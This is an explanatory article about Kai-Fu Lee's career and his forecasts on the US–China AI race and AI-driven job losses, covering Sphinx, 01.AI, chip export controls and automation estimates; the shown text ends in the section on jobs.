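# Kai-Fu Lee on the US–China AI race, lost jobs and existential risk

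## Who Kai-Fu Lee is and what he has written

Kai-Fu Lee (李开复, born 1961) is a Taiwanese computer scientist, investor and writer who works in Beijing. He built a landmark speech recognition system in the 1980s, then held senior jobs at Apple, Microsoft and Google. He chairs Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm that backs young Chinese technology companies, and runs 01.AI, an AI company he founded in 2023. Outside the industry he is best known for *AI Superpowers* (2018), in which he told American readers that China was catching up with the United States in AI and that the technology would put huge numbers of people out of work. For years he also held that fear of machines escaping human control distracted from those two problems. He has since revised parts of this, and much of the rest can now be checked.

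### From speech recognition to venture capital

Lee was born in Taipei, moved to Tennessee at eleven and studied computer science at Columbia. He went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for his doctorate, to work under the speech recognition pioneer Raj Reddy. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was paying Reddy's group to build a program that could transcribe continuous speech from any speaker, within a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Most of the project relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by specialists. One researcher, Victor Zue, could read the words off a spectrogram (a picture of sound), and researchers hoped to turn that skill into code.

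Lee asked Reddy to let him try a statistical approach instead. Reddy replied, as Lee told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), "I don't agree with you but I will support you." Lee's program, Sphinx, used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of sounds that the machine cannot observe directly, each of which can produce a range of acoustic signals with some probability. Sphinx estimated those probabilities from recordings of many speakers, then searched for the sequence of words most likely to have produced a new signal. Statistics from thousands of examples work better here than hand-written rules because the same sound varies with the speaker and the surrounding sounds in more ways than any specialist can list.

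By Lee's account, the expert systems got perhaps 50 or 60 per cent of words right, his first basic version got 70 or 80, and one Saturday he woke to find that the improved version had reached 96. Accuracy depended on the test. In *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system*, Lee, Hon and Reddy (1990) reported 96 per cent when a grammar narrowed the choice to the equivalent of 20 possible next words, 94 per cent when it narrowed the choice to 60, and 71 per cent when any of the 997 words could follow any other. In *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Reddy (1989) described Sphinx as the first system to recognise continuous speech accurately from a large vocabulary and any speaker, without training on that speaker's voice.

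Sphinx depended on expertise as well as data, too. Lee borrowed from the phoneticians, building separate models for the same sound in different surroundings (the "a" in "bat" and in "cat"), and a visiting Japanese researcher gave him a better way to represent the signal. But the lesson he drew was about data. Fred Jelinek, who led the speech work at IBM, used to say that there is no data like more data. Lee told Mitchell that he came to believe this strongly and still does, and he later applied the same idea to whole countries. For speech he had good grounds. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) reviewed four decades of the field in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* and named statistical learning, fed by massive training data and computing power, as the most significant force behind its progress.

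Lee joined Apple in 1990 and led its speech groups, and in 1992 he showed a Macintosh obeying spoken commands on live television. Accuracy then stopped improving. In *We Are Here To Create*, an essay for the website Edge, Lee (2018) blamed the stall on a shortage of training data and computing power, since "most of the technology was already invented." Geoffrey Hinton had been working on neural networks across the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon. Two decades later, with the internet's data and far faster chips, that line of work became deep learning, which trains layered neural networks on large amounts of data to recognise patterns, predict or decide. This delay may help explain why Lee came to think that, once a method is known, the advantage passes to whoever can apply it.

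In 1998 Microsoft hired Lee to open a research laboratory in Beijing, Microsoft Research China, later renamed Microsoft Research Asia. Lee had visited China in 1990 and been impressed by students who read under street lamps after the dormitory lights went out. In the 2019 podcast *Kai-Fu Lee on the Power of A.I. to Transform Humanity*, he told the interviewer Andrew Zuckerman that the laboratory hired bright people with poor training and taught them again from scratch, and that many now lead Chinese AI. His claim has some support, since Wang Jian, later chief technology officer of Alibaba, and Zhang Ya-Qin, later president of Baidu, both worked there. Lee's writing about the strength of Chinese engineers is therefore partly about people he hired.

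Lee moved to Google in 2005 to run its business in China. Microsoft sued, claiming that he was breaking a promise not to work for a competitor, and the two companies settled that December. While he was there, Google opened google.cn, a search site that left out results the Chinese government forbade. Google announced an end to the censorship in 2010, some months after he left. Most of his staff quit during his last year and a half, largely to start their own companies, and this seems to have affected him most. He told Zuckerman that he saw the excitement in their eyes and wanted a share of it.

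In September 2009 Lee left Google and started Innovation Works, a $115 million fund that later became Sinovation Ventures. By 2023 it was managing $3 billion, according to TIME. That year he founded 01.AI to build large language models. These are deep learning systems trained on text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are based on them. The company has since shifted towards selling AI applications to businesses.

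### The books and the essays

Lee had written several bestsellers in Chinese, many of them advice for students, before he wrote one about AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能), which he published with the engineer Wang Yonggang in May 2017, explains the technology to general readers in China and argues that people should prepare to work alongside it.

A month later, Lee published *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a *New York Times* opinion piece that outlines nearly everything he has argued since. He set aside the prospect of machines surpassing and controlling us as hundreds of years away, "if ever". The more urgent problem, he argued, was that existing AI tools would eliminate jobs on a wide scale and concentrate profits in a few companies, most of them American or Chinese. He wanted governments to tax those companies heavily and support people who retrained or did voluntary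 care work. He thought countries without large AI companies to tax would become economically dependent on either the United States or China.

Lee added a personal argument in his TED talk in April 2018. After doctors found in 2013 that he had advanced lymphoma, he came to regret the years he had spent answering emails twice a night and giving his family the minimum. He told the audience that machines should take the routine work and people should turn to work that needs compassion. His essay *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence* makes the same case at more length and proposes "doctors of love" who would sit with patients while software handled the diagnosis.

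Lee published *AI Superpowers* in September 2018. In the first half, he argues that AI has entered what he calls an "age of implementation", in which applying known methods matters more than discovering new ones, and that China is well suited to it. The second half is about work and what purpose people will have once machines do most of it.

Lee wrote *AI 2041* (2021) with Chen Qiufan, a Chinese science fiction writer who had once worked at Google. Chen supplied ten short stories set around the world in 2041, and after each one Lee explains how the technology in it works, how far along it is and what could go wrong. In the opening story, "The Golden Elephant", a family in Mumbai signs up with an insurer whose deep learning system adjusts their premiums to their behaviour, and the premiums start to rise as the daughter gets close to a boy of lower caste. No programmer had given the system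 any information about caste, but it learned the old prejudice from the data while minimising the insurer's costs. Lee then explains how deep learning optimises for a single numerical goal and why that can hurt people whom the goal leaves out.

The two authors required the technology in each story to be plausible within twenty years. No plot could therefore depend on anything Lee believed to be further off than 2041, which in 2021 included machines with general intelligence.

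His latest book in English, *AI Native*, was published on 15 September 2026. Lee (2026) tells executives to reorganise their companies around AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, instead of using AI only in minor parts of the business. A Chinese book on similar themes had come out by August. His earlier book *AI Superpowers* was written for citizens and governments.

### His interests

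Lee openly invests in and sells the automation he warns about. In the 2017 opinion piece, he asked readers to imagine the gains to a lender that could issue 30 million loans a year with almost no human involvement, and added in brackets that his firm had invested in such a company. The company was Smart Finance, whose app decides on a loan in seconds. 01.AI sells businesses the kind of system that *AI Native* urges them to adopt. Investors in Chinese AI also benefit when people believe it is strong, and investors in AI anywhere benefit when lawmakers think of superintelligence as science fiction.

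Not all of Lee's proposals would benefit him financially, though. The high taxes he proposes for profitable AI companies would fall on the firms he hopes to own shares in. His forecasts can also be right even though he has a financial stake in them. That stake is a good reason to check them against the record, not to dismiss them unread.

The political limits on what Lee can say are harder to allow for. In February 2013 he posted on Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter, a summary of a newspaper article about how the country's slow, unstable internet was putting off foreign businesses. Weibo barred him for three days. He had also backed the staff of a Guangzhou newspaper in a standoff with censors that January, and he criticised the government for blocking GitHub, a website where programmers share code. So he was willing to speak out, at least then, and he learned that he could be punished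 for it. Someone whose company and investments depend on official goodwill has good reason to choose his subjects carefully, so if he says little against a Chinese policy, that is weak evidence that he agrees with it.

Lee's standing looked comfortable in August 2026, when *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, carried an article under his name, *靠什么赢在AI时代* (2026), roughly "What it takes to win in the AI age". Lee, whom the paper identified as chief executive of 01.AI, urged Chinese firms to become "AI native" and told readers not to think of the amount of work as fixed. Even if AI takes on 80 per cent of it, he said, people's opportunities and incomes can multiply. That is much more optimistic than his *New York Times* piece. A reporter for the newspaper compiled the text from an interview, so some of the optimism may be the paper's, but the message also suits Lee's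 business interest in selling AI to companies.

### The terms and the three arguments

Lee's case often depends on the meaning of a few terms, including narrow AI, which is AI that does one kind of task well but cannot transfer that ability to others. His usual example is an automated loan officer that uses all the data it has on an applicant to estimate the chance of repayment, and can do nothing else.

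Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. Lee has not always used the term that way. In 2017, his "general" AI had to be self-aware, feel and understand emotions, and reason with common sense across many subjects. A program could outperform people in almost every office job and still fail that test because it had no feelings. TIME's 2023 profile of him defined AGI as the ability to perform most cognitive tasks better than a human, which does not require feelings. What he means when he says that AGI is far away or close therefore depends heavily on which definition he is using.

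Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people in nearly every field. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

Lee makes three main claims. The first is that China would match the United States in AI, because in an age of implementation plentiful data, driven entrepreneurs, competent engineers and a supportive government matter more than the best scientists. The second is that AI would take over so much routine work, and create so few new jobs, that governments would have to tax those who gained most from AI and pay people for retraining, care and community service. The third is that talk of superintelligence was a distraction, because deep learning yields only narrow AI and no engineer knew how to get from there to general AI.

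## Why Lee expected China to match the United States

Lee's forecast about China started from his view that deep learning's big breakthrough had come around 2012. He saw no other of that size on the way, and thought the remaining work was to apply the method in lending, medicine, factories and cars, which would take years. He called this the age of implementation, which had replaced an age of discovery led by the country with the best scientists. By 2018 the algorithms were "pretty well known to many practitioners", he said in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, so speed, execution, capital and data would now matter most.

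Lee had learned from Sphinx that, among competitors with the same algorithms, whoever trains on more data usually gets the better system. A better system attracts more users, who generate more data. A country gets ahead by starting that loop in as many industries as it can, which is why Lee emphasized China's data, entrepreneurs, engineers and government. In *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, Chandler (2018) took the book to mean that China would overtake the United States within a decade.

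### The four ingredients

Lee wrote, "If data is the new oil, then China is the new Saudi Arabia." China had more than 800 million internet users, but Lee put more weight on how useful their data was. He conceded to IEEE Spectrum that Google probably had more users than Tencent, which owns the Chinese app WeChat. But Google's users were scattered across the world, and data from Estonia may not improve a product in India. Tencent's users shared a language and many habits. They also spent half their time online in WeChat, where they could chat, shop, pay and order dinner, so Tencent knew far more about each user than Google did.

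Lee describes these entrepreneurs in a chapter of *AI Superpowers* called "Copycats in the Coliseum". His main example is Wang Xing, who copied Friendster, Facebook and Twitter before founding Meituan in 2010 on the model of the American discount site Groupon. By Lee's count, more than 5,000 Chinese companies tried the same idea. Groupon's Chinese venture failed, while Meituan outlasted its rivals and expanded into food delivery. "There is creativity, but it's just one tool," Lee told IEEE Spectrum. In his account, a good idea does not protect a company when anyone can copy its product within weeks, and the survivors are the companies that cut costs, work the longest hours and keep changing the product.

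Lee describes Chinese engineers as diligent more than brilliant. He recalls lecturing at the University of Science and Technology of China in 1999. According to SuperSummary's study guide to his book *AI Superpowers*, the students were attentive and hardworking but lacked technology and good learning materials. Once researchers everywhere published their work online, such students could catch up. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lee said that an American engineer faced with poor data looks for an algorithm that tolerates errors, while a Chinese engineer asks for more data and may work with thousands of people who label and correct it.

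Lee begins his account of the government's role with the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, and in May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top player. Lee calls this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into the space race. In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan, which set goals of keeping pace with the leading countries by 2020, making major breakthroughs by 2025 and becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Officials are unlikely to have drafted the plan in the two months after Ke Jie's defeat, so if Go prompted it at all, the 2016 match is the more likely cause.

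Lee thought the plan mattered mostly as a signal to local officials, who compete to carry out Beijing's priorities. He had seen this work with the Avenue of the Entrepreneurs, a Beijing street of start-up offices. According to SuperSummary, central and local governments subsidised the street heavily, and other cities then copied it. Lee admitted that such campaigns waste money, but thought the waste was worth it when the technology is important enough.

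### The four waves

Lee divided the applications of AI into four overlapping waves and scored the United States and China in each, for 2018 and for five years later. In the scores below, the US number is listed before China's.

| Wave | What the AI does | 2018 | Forecast for 2023 | Outcome by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Learns from clicks and purchases what to show each user | 50–50 | 40–60 | Broadly right |
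| Business | Finds patterns in company records, such as loans or repairs | 90–10 | 70–30 | US still ahead; little sign of the narrowing |
| Perception | Recognises faces, speech and surroundings | 40–60 | 20–80 | Right about China's lead in use |
| Autonomous | Drives cars, flies drones, runs robots | 90–10 | 50–50 | Roughly right for robotaxis |

Lee gave no method for his scores, so only their direction can be checked. His forecast for internet AI was the most accurate. Bowery Capital, summarising the book, highlights Toutiao, a news app from the Chinese company ByteDance that chose stories by algorithm and already had almost 120 million daily users. ByteDance then took the same approach abroad with TikTok, which passed a billion monthly users in 2021. Instagram and YouTube copied it. In perception, Chinese police forces and businesses used face recognition on a far larger scale than any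 American customer. The two countries were nearly level in robotaxis by 2023, when Baidu in China and Waymo in the United States both sold driverless rides.

Business AI fit this expectation less well. In a talk at Stanford, *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025), Lee said that American companies pay a lot for software that helps their staff, and that this money funds better tools. That cycle had not yet started in China, where cloud computing use was six or seven years behind.

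A larger problem is that the table has no row for software that writes. An American company released ChatGPT in November 2022, within Lee's five-year window. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Wire China a story he called apocryphal, in which a senior Chinese official calls Lee to ask, "How come the Americans came up with Chat-GPT?"

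### What the critics said

Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding reviewed the book in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2018 and thought Lee had overrated Chinese data. Data suits particular purposes, so a billion food orders will improve a delivery app but do very little for a tank or a cancer scan. They also said he had oversold state investments that often disappoint, neglected kinds of AI other than deep learning, and treated AI as a contest in which one country's gain is the other's loss.

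Lee has since accepted much of the point about data. He said at Stanford that the United States may have even more usable data than China for training a large language model, because the text has to be good. In 2018 he had meant the data an app collects as people use it, and ByteDance does support him on that. In Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, a 2026 interview, he said that China's advantage shrank when models began to learn from the public internet, where the English text was especially good. He expects the advantage to return as companies train on sound, video and recordings of the physical world, but that depends on the new data mattering as much as he thinks.

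He also underrated research. The book's central premise was that no breakthrough comparable to deep learning was near, but Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in June 2017, more than a year before the book came out. The transformer changed which resources mattered, even if it can be called a refinement of deep learning, which would leave the premise technically correct. Text from the open web replaced data from apps, and the scarce resource became computing power, which required tens of thousands of expensive chips of a kind that only American companies designed.

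Chinese researchers were excited about transformers too, but their employers wouldn't pay for the work. At Stanford, Lee recalled urging China's big companies to buy the necessary chips before ChatGPT existed, without success, because the technology was costly and had no obvious customers. By his account, a state-backed institute in Beijing was the first to buy a thousand. The state's help worked rather well, but the companies were late because of the practicality Lee had praised in them, and this damages his original argument more than the missing data does.

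The book's treatment of surveillance is harder to defend. Lee counts Chinese users' willingness to trade privacy for convenience as an advantage, and at Stanford he said again that they are "not as concerned" about privacy. That may be true of people choosing an app, but it has no bearing on people who walk past a police camera, and police were among the main customers of the perception companies that he expected to lead the world. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department blacklisted several of these companies for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. They included Megvii, in which Lee's venture fund had been an early investor.

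In *对话李开复* ("In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee"), Lee told Song (2026) that his company 01.AI has built an assistant that reads the company's meetings, identifies key staff and warns when someone may be about to resign. At Stanford he said that such a system can also identify who is obstructing progress, and that this appeals to Chinese chief executives, while some Western ones would worry about eavesdropping.

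### 01.AI and the cost of competing

01.AI began in March 2023 as an attempt to build the kind of model that China's big companies had been slow to fund. It stocked up on Nvidia chips before US rules tightened, borrowing from Lee's venture fund to pay for them. Within eight months, investors valued it at more than $1 billion. Its first model, Yi-34B, came out that November as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and adapt. It had 34 billion parameters, the values that a network adjusts during training. It topped a ranking of base models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, ahead of Llama 2 from the American company Meta.

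Then the developer Eric Hartford pointed out that Yi-34B had the same architecture as Llama, except for the names of two components. 01.AI replied that it had trained the model from scratch, had renamed the components during its experiments and would change the names back. An architecture is the layout of a network. The expensive part is the training that sets the parameters, and nobody showed that 01.AI had copied Llama's parameters. Many developers reused Llama's design, but most acknowledged it. The episode fits Lee's theory quite well, since a Chinese team had taken a published American method and executed it better than its inventors had.

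01.AI followed with Yi-Lightning in October 2024. The company came joint third, behind OpenAI and Google, in a ranking of AI companies by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The company said that training had taken 2,000 chips and $3 million, against an estimated $80 million to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. That is $1,500 a chip, or roughly a month's rent at the time. The figure is believable for one successful training run, but it would not also cover salaries, failed experiments or the work on earlier models. GPT-4 was also more than a year old by then, and it costs less to copy a result than to reach it first.

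In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek said it had trained the model cheaply on less advanced chips, and it published the weights. Customers could now get a model close to the world's best for free, so small companies had little reason to build their own. Lee told Reuters reporters Mo and Wu that it had become "courageous" for a start-up to invest in proprietary models. By March, 01.AI had stopped training large models from scratch.

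*Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as Lee conceding the race after DeepSeek. At Stanford, Lee mentioned how good DeepSeek's people were but talked more about money. He said American companies were heading for training budgets of a trillion dollars and Chinese companies for a billion, and "I saw no prospect of raising a billion dollars." In 2018 he had listed capital among China's advantages, but six years later he could not raise enough to stay in the race, even as one of the country's best-connected investors.

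By its own figures, the company has done better since it gave up. Lee told Mo and Wu that it had revenue of $15 million in 2024. Song reports orders of about 500 million yuan (some $70 million) for 2025 and contracts worth 1.5 billion yuan, not yet revenue, for 2026. Lee explained that he ruled out consumer apps because the giants control the traffic, and that ordinary business customers wanted small jobs, such as a customer service agent, which they awarded to the lowest bidder. So he goes to chief executives instead. He had met more than a hundred in a year, and 10 to 15 per cent of these talks end in a contract. He follows the example of Palantir, an American company that sends engineers to work inside a customer's organisation and fit software to its data. One joint venture, with the agricultural group CP, applies AI to raising chickens.

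TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) reports that 01.AI now adapts open-weight models from other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and earns about half its revenue abroad. It closed public access to its own models in September 2026. A month later, state-backed investors in Hangzhou put in hundreds of millions of yuan, and the company agreed to set up its headquarters there. Chang's *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot* (2026) reports that it hopes to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027. Lee is now an implementer with government backing, much like the people in his book, although he sells to businesses, the market where he rates China lowest.

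### The study group

Lee now claims less for China than he did in 2018. He told the *Financial Times* early in 2026 that the United States accounts for the great majority of breakthroughs and that Chinese teams then work out how to build something similar (he reposted the interview as NetEase's *金融时报对话李开复*). He compared this to landing on the moon, which is much easier once somebody has shown it can be done. A Chinese company may deduce the method, find another one, or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

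Lee attributes the difference between the two countries to what their companies believe about AGI (here, AI with human-level cognitive abilities). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each expect the first company to reach AGI to crush the rest, so they spend enormous sums and keep their methods secret. Chinese companies expect everyone to reach it within months of each other. They behave like a "study group", in which one publishes a model and the others take it apart. Their shareholders also want profits. "Alibaba isn't going to lose $10bn the next quarter," Lee said. At Stanford he asked why anyone should spend a trillion dollars on experiments when a billion buys a chance to learn from whoever does.

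The strategy is sensible for a follower, but it depends on somebody else continuing to pay for the experiments and on the follower being able to learn the results. Lee told Capgemini that Anthropic had offered its powerful Mythos model only to leading American technology companies. Other companies can't distil the model without access to it. The strategy would also fail if AGI arrived suddenly, which Lee thinks unlikely but does not rule out.

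If Lee is right, the two countries would divide the market. American companies would earn most of the profit, like Apple, and Chinese open-weight models would have most of the users, like Android, because they cost a sixth to a tenth as much to run. "Matching" the United States now means reaching more customers with products that are nearly as good.

### Chips and export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, McGuire, who served in the Biden administration, said officials did this because they expected models to keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, so chips would matter more each year.

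Lee has described the effects of the chip controls in several ways. He told Mo and Wu in 2025 that the controls were a "double edged sword" that caused short-term trouble but forced Chinese companies to innovate. At Stanford that December, he called them a "nuisance" for companies that wanted to spend a billion dollars on training and might not get the chips. He said that Chinese companies neither wanted nor could afford trillion-dollar training runs anyway. He added that ByteDance could train abroad and that Chinese chips were good enough for running finished models, though mostly not for training them. In 2026 he told Capgemini that the effects were still unclear, yet at a Shanghai conference in July he said that the controls had failed, and blamed any shortage of chips on frugality or insufficient supply. In November he told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Chinese companies are born to make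 money*, that the controls had shaped Chinese strategy but were not the main reason for its thrift.

These statements are hard to reconcile. If the controls forced engineers to become efficient, the controls were more than a nuisance, and with more chips the same engineers would presumably have built better models. If the main limit was money, the controls weren't a major cause of the efficiency. Lee leans toward this second explanation in an undated remark. The page *Kai-Fu Lee* on the interview site CEOInterviews.AI quotes him as saying that Chinese models are cheaper because the companies are "poor". Insufficient supply is also an odd alternative to the controls, since the controls are meant to restrict supply.

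It would be consistent to make the weaker claim that Chinese companies had little money, the controls reduced what that money could buy, and both pressures made their engineers careful. But that would mean the controls did slow China down, and the dispute is over how much. The controls may still prove a mistake in the long run. *I told you so* (Gordon, 2026) reports the view of Rakesh Kumar, a professor who has written a book on chips, that they pushed China into building its own chip industry. Some of this is already visible. Lee said at Stanford that seven or eight Chinese chip start-ups were going public at valuations of $5 billion to $10 billion.

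### How large the gap is

Lee's estimates of China's lag behind the United States have changed with new model releases. In 2025 he told Mo and Wu that DeepSeek had cut the lag from six to nine months to about three in some core technologies, and that China led in a few areas. By the time of the NetEase interview, he thought Google's Gemini had widened the lag to perhaps 12 months, and he expected it to vary around six. In November 2026 he put it at six to 12 months. He also told Capgemini that Chinese models are 90 to 95 per cent as capable as American ones on less than a tenth of the training budget, but did not say how he measured capability. His company sells adaptations of Chinese models, so he has a reason to think them nearly as good.

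Other observers put the gap at about the same size. Eleanor Olcott, who interviewed Lee for the *Financial Times*, gave the consensus as six to 12 months, and Kumar told Gordon that Chinese models were now "very, very close" to American ones. But a consensus is not a measurement, and "very close" is vague. Lee also does not claim that the two countries have similar resources. In the NetEase interview, he said the United States had most of the world's top researchers and vast computing power.

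Outsiders can compare only the models they can use, so their estimates leave out any that laboratories in either country have not released. A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap when the leaders are speeding up, because they make more progress in the same six months.

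## How Lee expects AI to take jobs, and what he would do about it

Lee believed that AI had entered an age of implementation, in which companies only have to apply methods that already exist. If so, they can start replacing workers at once. In 2018 he told Byron Reese, in Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Dr. Kai-Fu Lee*, that his firm was investing in companies that meant to automate seven kinds of job, including telemarketing, dishwashing and fruit picking. He guessed that these came to 150 million jobs worldwide, and said that watching this happen had prompted him to write *AI Superpowers*.

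### How a job disappears

In his 2017 *New York Times* piece, Lee argued that AI differs from earlier machines because it removes jobs without replacing them. Earlier machines usually still needed people to operate them, so factories took work from artisans but gave it to assembly-line workers. Lee explained in *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence* that when AI takes over a task, it often does so completely. A shop that no longer needs cashiers doesn't need "super cashiers" either, he told Reese. Software also costs almost nothing to copy. Lee told IEEE Spectrum that once a system works, its owner pays only for the server, electricity and bandwidth, so companies must automate to stay competitive.

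AI can also reduce the number of workers an employer needs without being able to do their whole job. Lee guessed that AI could do 10 per cent of a paralegal's work in 2018 and might do 50 per cent ten years later. A law firm could then handle the same cases with half as many paralegals.

Lee thought economists had mostly overlooked the jobs that would be lost when new companies took customers from existing ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a 2019 talk, he gave the example of Smart Finance, a lending app his firm had funded. The app takes data from the applicant's phone, including the battery level, which turned out to be slightly correlated with repayment. A company like this, which never had loan officers, can eliminate jobs at a bank by taking its customers, even if the bank automates nothing. Lee expected automated restaurants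 to take customers from fast-food chains in the same way by charging a third to a half of the price, though McDonald's and KFC still rely on human crews.

Reese replied that cash machines had made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and hired more tellers. He added that American factories had switched to steam and then to electricity within a few decades, with no visible effect on the unemployment figures. Lee bet that tellers would be largely gone by 2028. He agreed that AI would eventually create many jobs, but said he couldn't name 150 million new ones. That is a weak argument, because nobody in 1993 could have named the jobs the internet would create. His argument about time is better, because new jobs that arrive over 30 or 50 years do little for a dishwasher who loses work this year, and many of them will need skills that a dishwasher doesn't have.

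### Two charts and four jobs

In *AI Superpowers*, Lee drew two charts to show which jobs were at risk, one for cognitive work and one for physical work. On both, the vertical axis shows how much a job depends on dealing with people. The horizontal axis for cognitive work runs from optimising a known goal to creativity and strategy. For physical work, it runs from simple movements in an orderly place to skilled movements in an unpredictable one.

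A consumer loan underwriter predicts repayment from data and hardly needs to meet the applicant, so the job falls in what Lee calls the "danger zone". A schoolteacher sets and marks a lot of routine exercises, but pupils also need an adult who knows them. Lee puts teaching in the "human veneer", where the machine does much of the work and a person deals with people. Plumbers don't need much social skill, but every house has different pipes, so Lee expects machines to take over their work by "slow creep". Looking after an old person at home takes careful hands as well as warmth, so that job is in the "safe zone".

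These positions depend on what AI can do. Lee drew the charts when AI could optimise for a goal people had set but couldn't write a usable report or illustrate a game.

### Where the 40 to 50 per cent came from

Lee started from three studies whose estimates differed widely. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford asked machine learning researchers whether machines could do each of 70 occupations. They used an algorithm to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, and concluded that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk. In 2016, economists working for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, objected that people in the same occupation do different things. They used survey data on workers' actual tasks and estimated 9 per cent. A year later the accounting firm PwC applied a different algorithm to the same kind of data and got 38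 per cent by the early 2030s.

Lee preferred the high figures. He told Reese that even Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent was probably too low, because they had not allowed for deep learning. He also thought that two countries pushing the technology forward would get further than one. In the book he took PwC's 38 per cent as the share of jobs that machines could replace one by one, and added about 10 per cent, by his own judgement, for industries that new companies would rebuild from the ground up. Strategic Finance quotes his conclusion that within 15 years AI "will technically be able to replace around 40-50% of jobs" in the United States.

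In *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’*, McGregor, a friend of Lee's who read an advance copy, expected reviewers to seize on the number and pointed out that Lee was describing what machines could do. A job is "technically" automatable even if a union, a regulator or a cautious manager keeps a person in it. Lee thought that such obstacles, along with new jobs, might cut the resulting unemployment to between 20 and 25 per cent, or even to between 10 and 20 per cent.

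Those lower figures are still alarming, given that American unemployment peaked at 24.9 per cent in 1933, during the Great Depression. Lee also expected people who kept their jobs to lose bargaining power as more unemployed people competed for fewer jobs. AI and Faith notes that he cited an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that 80 per cent of workers would be displaced or earn lower wages.

### Half of all jobs by 2027

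Lee has also made a much looser claim. In *Why your Arts degree could give you an advantage*, Gershgorn (2017) reported in May that Lee believed AI would automate half of all human jobs in ten years, extrapolating from Frey and Osborne's Oxford study. But Frey and Osborne had written only about American jobs, and about what machines could do in "perhaps a decade or two". Lee dropped the first two limits and took the shorter period. He repeated the claim on CNBC that November. In an undated opinion piece, *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*, he wrote that roughly half of all jobs "will disappear in the next decade".

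He was more careful elsewhere. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reported that he told a conference AI could do half of current job *tasks* in 10 to 15 years. *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years* (Reisinger, 2019) reported that in January 2019 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that 40 per cent of the world's jobs could be replaced. According to Entrepreneur, he was then less definite about the date in the same interview, saying "whether it is 15 or 25 years".

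In March 2024 an editor asked Lee whether the 2027 forecast still held, and he replied, "It's actually uncannily accurate" (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*). His evidence was that "everybody's on the bandwagon" after generative AI, which is a claim about how many people agreed with him, not about how many jobs had gone. With a year to go, far fewer than half of all jobs have disappeared, and the 2027 version will be wrong.

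### What Lee changed after ChatGPT

In November 2017, before ChatGPT was released, Lee told CNBC that white-collar jobs would go first because software alone could do them, while much blue-collar work needs hand-eye coordination, according to Futurism's *Former Google China President Says AI Will Take Over Jobs*. In an earlier interview with VentureBeat, he had said that construction jobs would be the first to go.

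Lee's views have changed more on creative and strategic work. WBUR (2018) quoted him as saying that AI could not do creative jobs such as scientist, storyteller and artist. In a talk to The Economic Club of New York (2024), he described a Chinese games company that had cut its staff from 1,300 to 800 in one month by using AI instead of graphic artists to create its images.

By August 2026 Lee was advising people to move towards work with little data, open-ended problems, physical labour or close human relationships. Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reports that he compared an assembly line, where AI will overwhelm people, with repairing air conditioners, where every job is different. He thinks manual work is safer for now because robots lag well behind language models. He still thinks only people can do the most creative work, such as inventing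 the iPhone or reusable rockets, but that exception covers few people and does not include ordinary illustrators.

On 2 December 2026 Lee said that 40 per cent was now "a very conservative estimate", because language models and agents had arrived faster than he predicted. *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026) lists analysis, brainstorming, strategy and "a lot of execution" as the work Lee considers most at risk. That would cover most software engineering. In 2018 he had said AI couldn't do strategy. He gave no new figure or deadline with the revised forecast and didn't say whether he meant jobs machines could do or jobs people would lose, so it is harder to check than the old one.

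Lee does expect one new kind of job. He said companies will need people to direct AI workers and answer for their mistakes, because AI cannot be held responsible. But he told the same audience that a company could add 10,000 AI workers, and it would be unlikely to hire that many people to supervise them.

### The labour market so far

Unemployment has so far come nowhere close to what Lee feared. In February 2024 he predicted that AI's effect on US employment would be "very pronounced" that year. The unemployment rate rose from 3.7 per cent in January to 4.1 per cent in December. Employment figures can test his expectations about actual job losses, but not whether 40 per cent of jobs are technically automatable.

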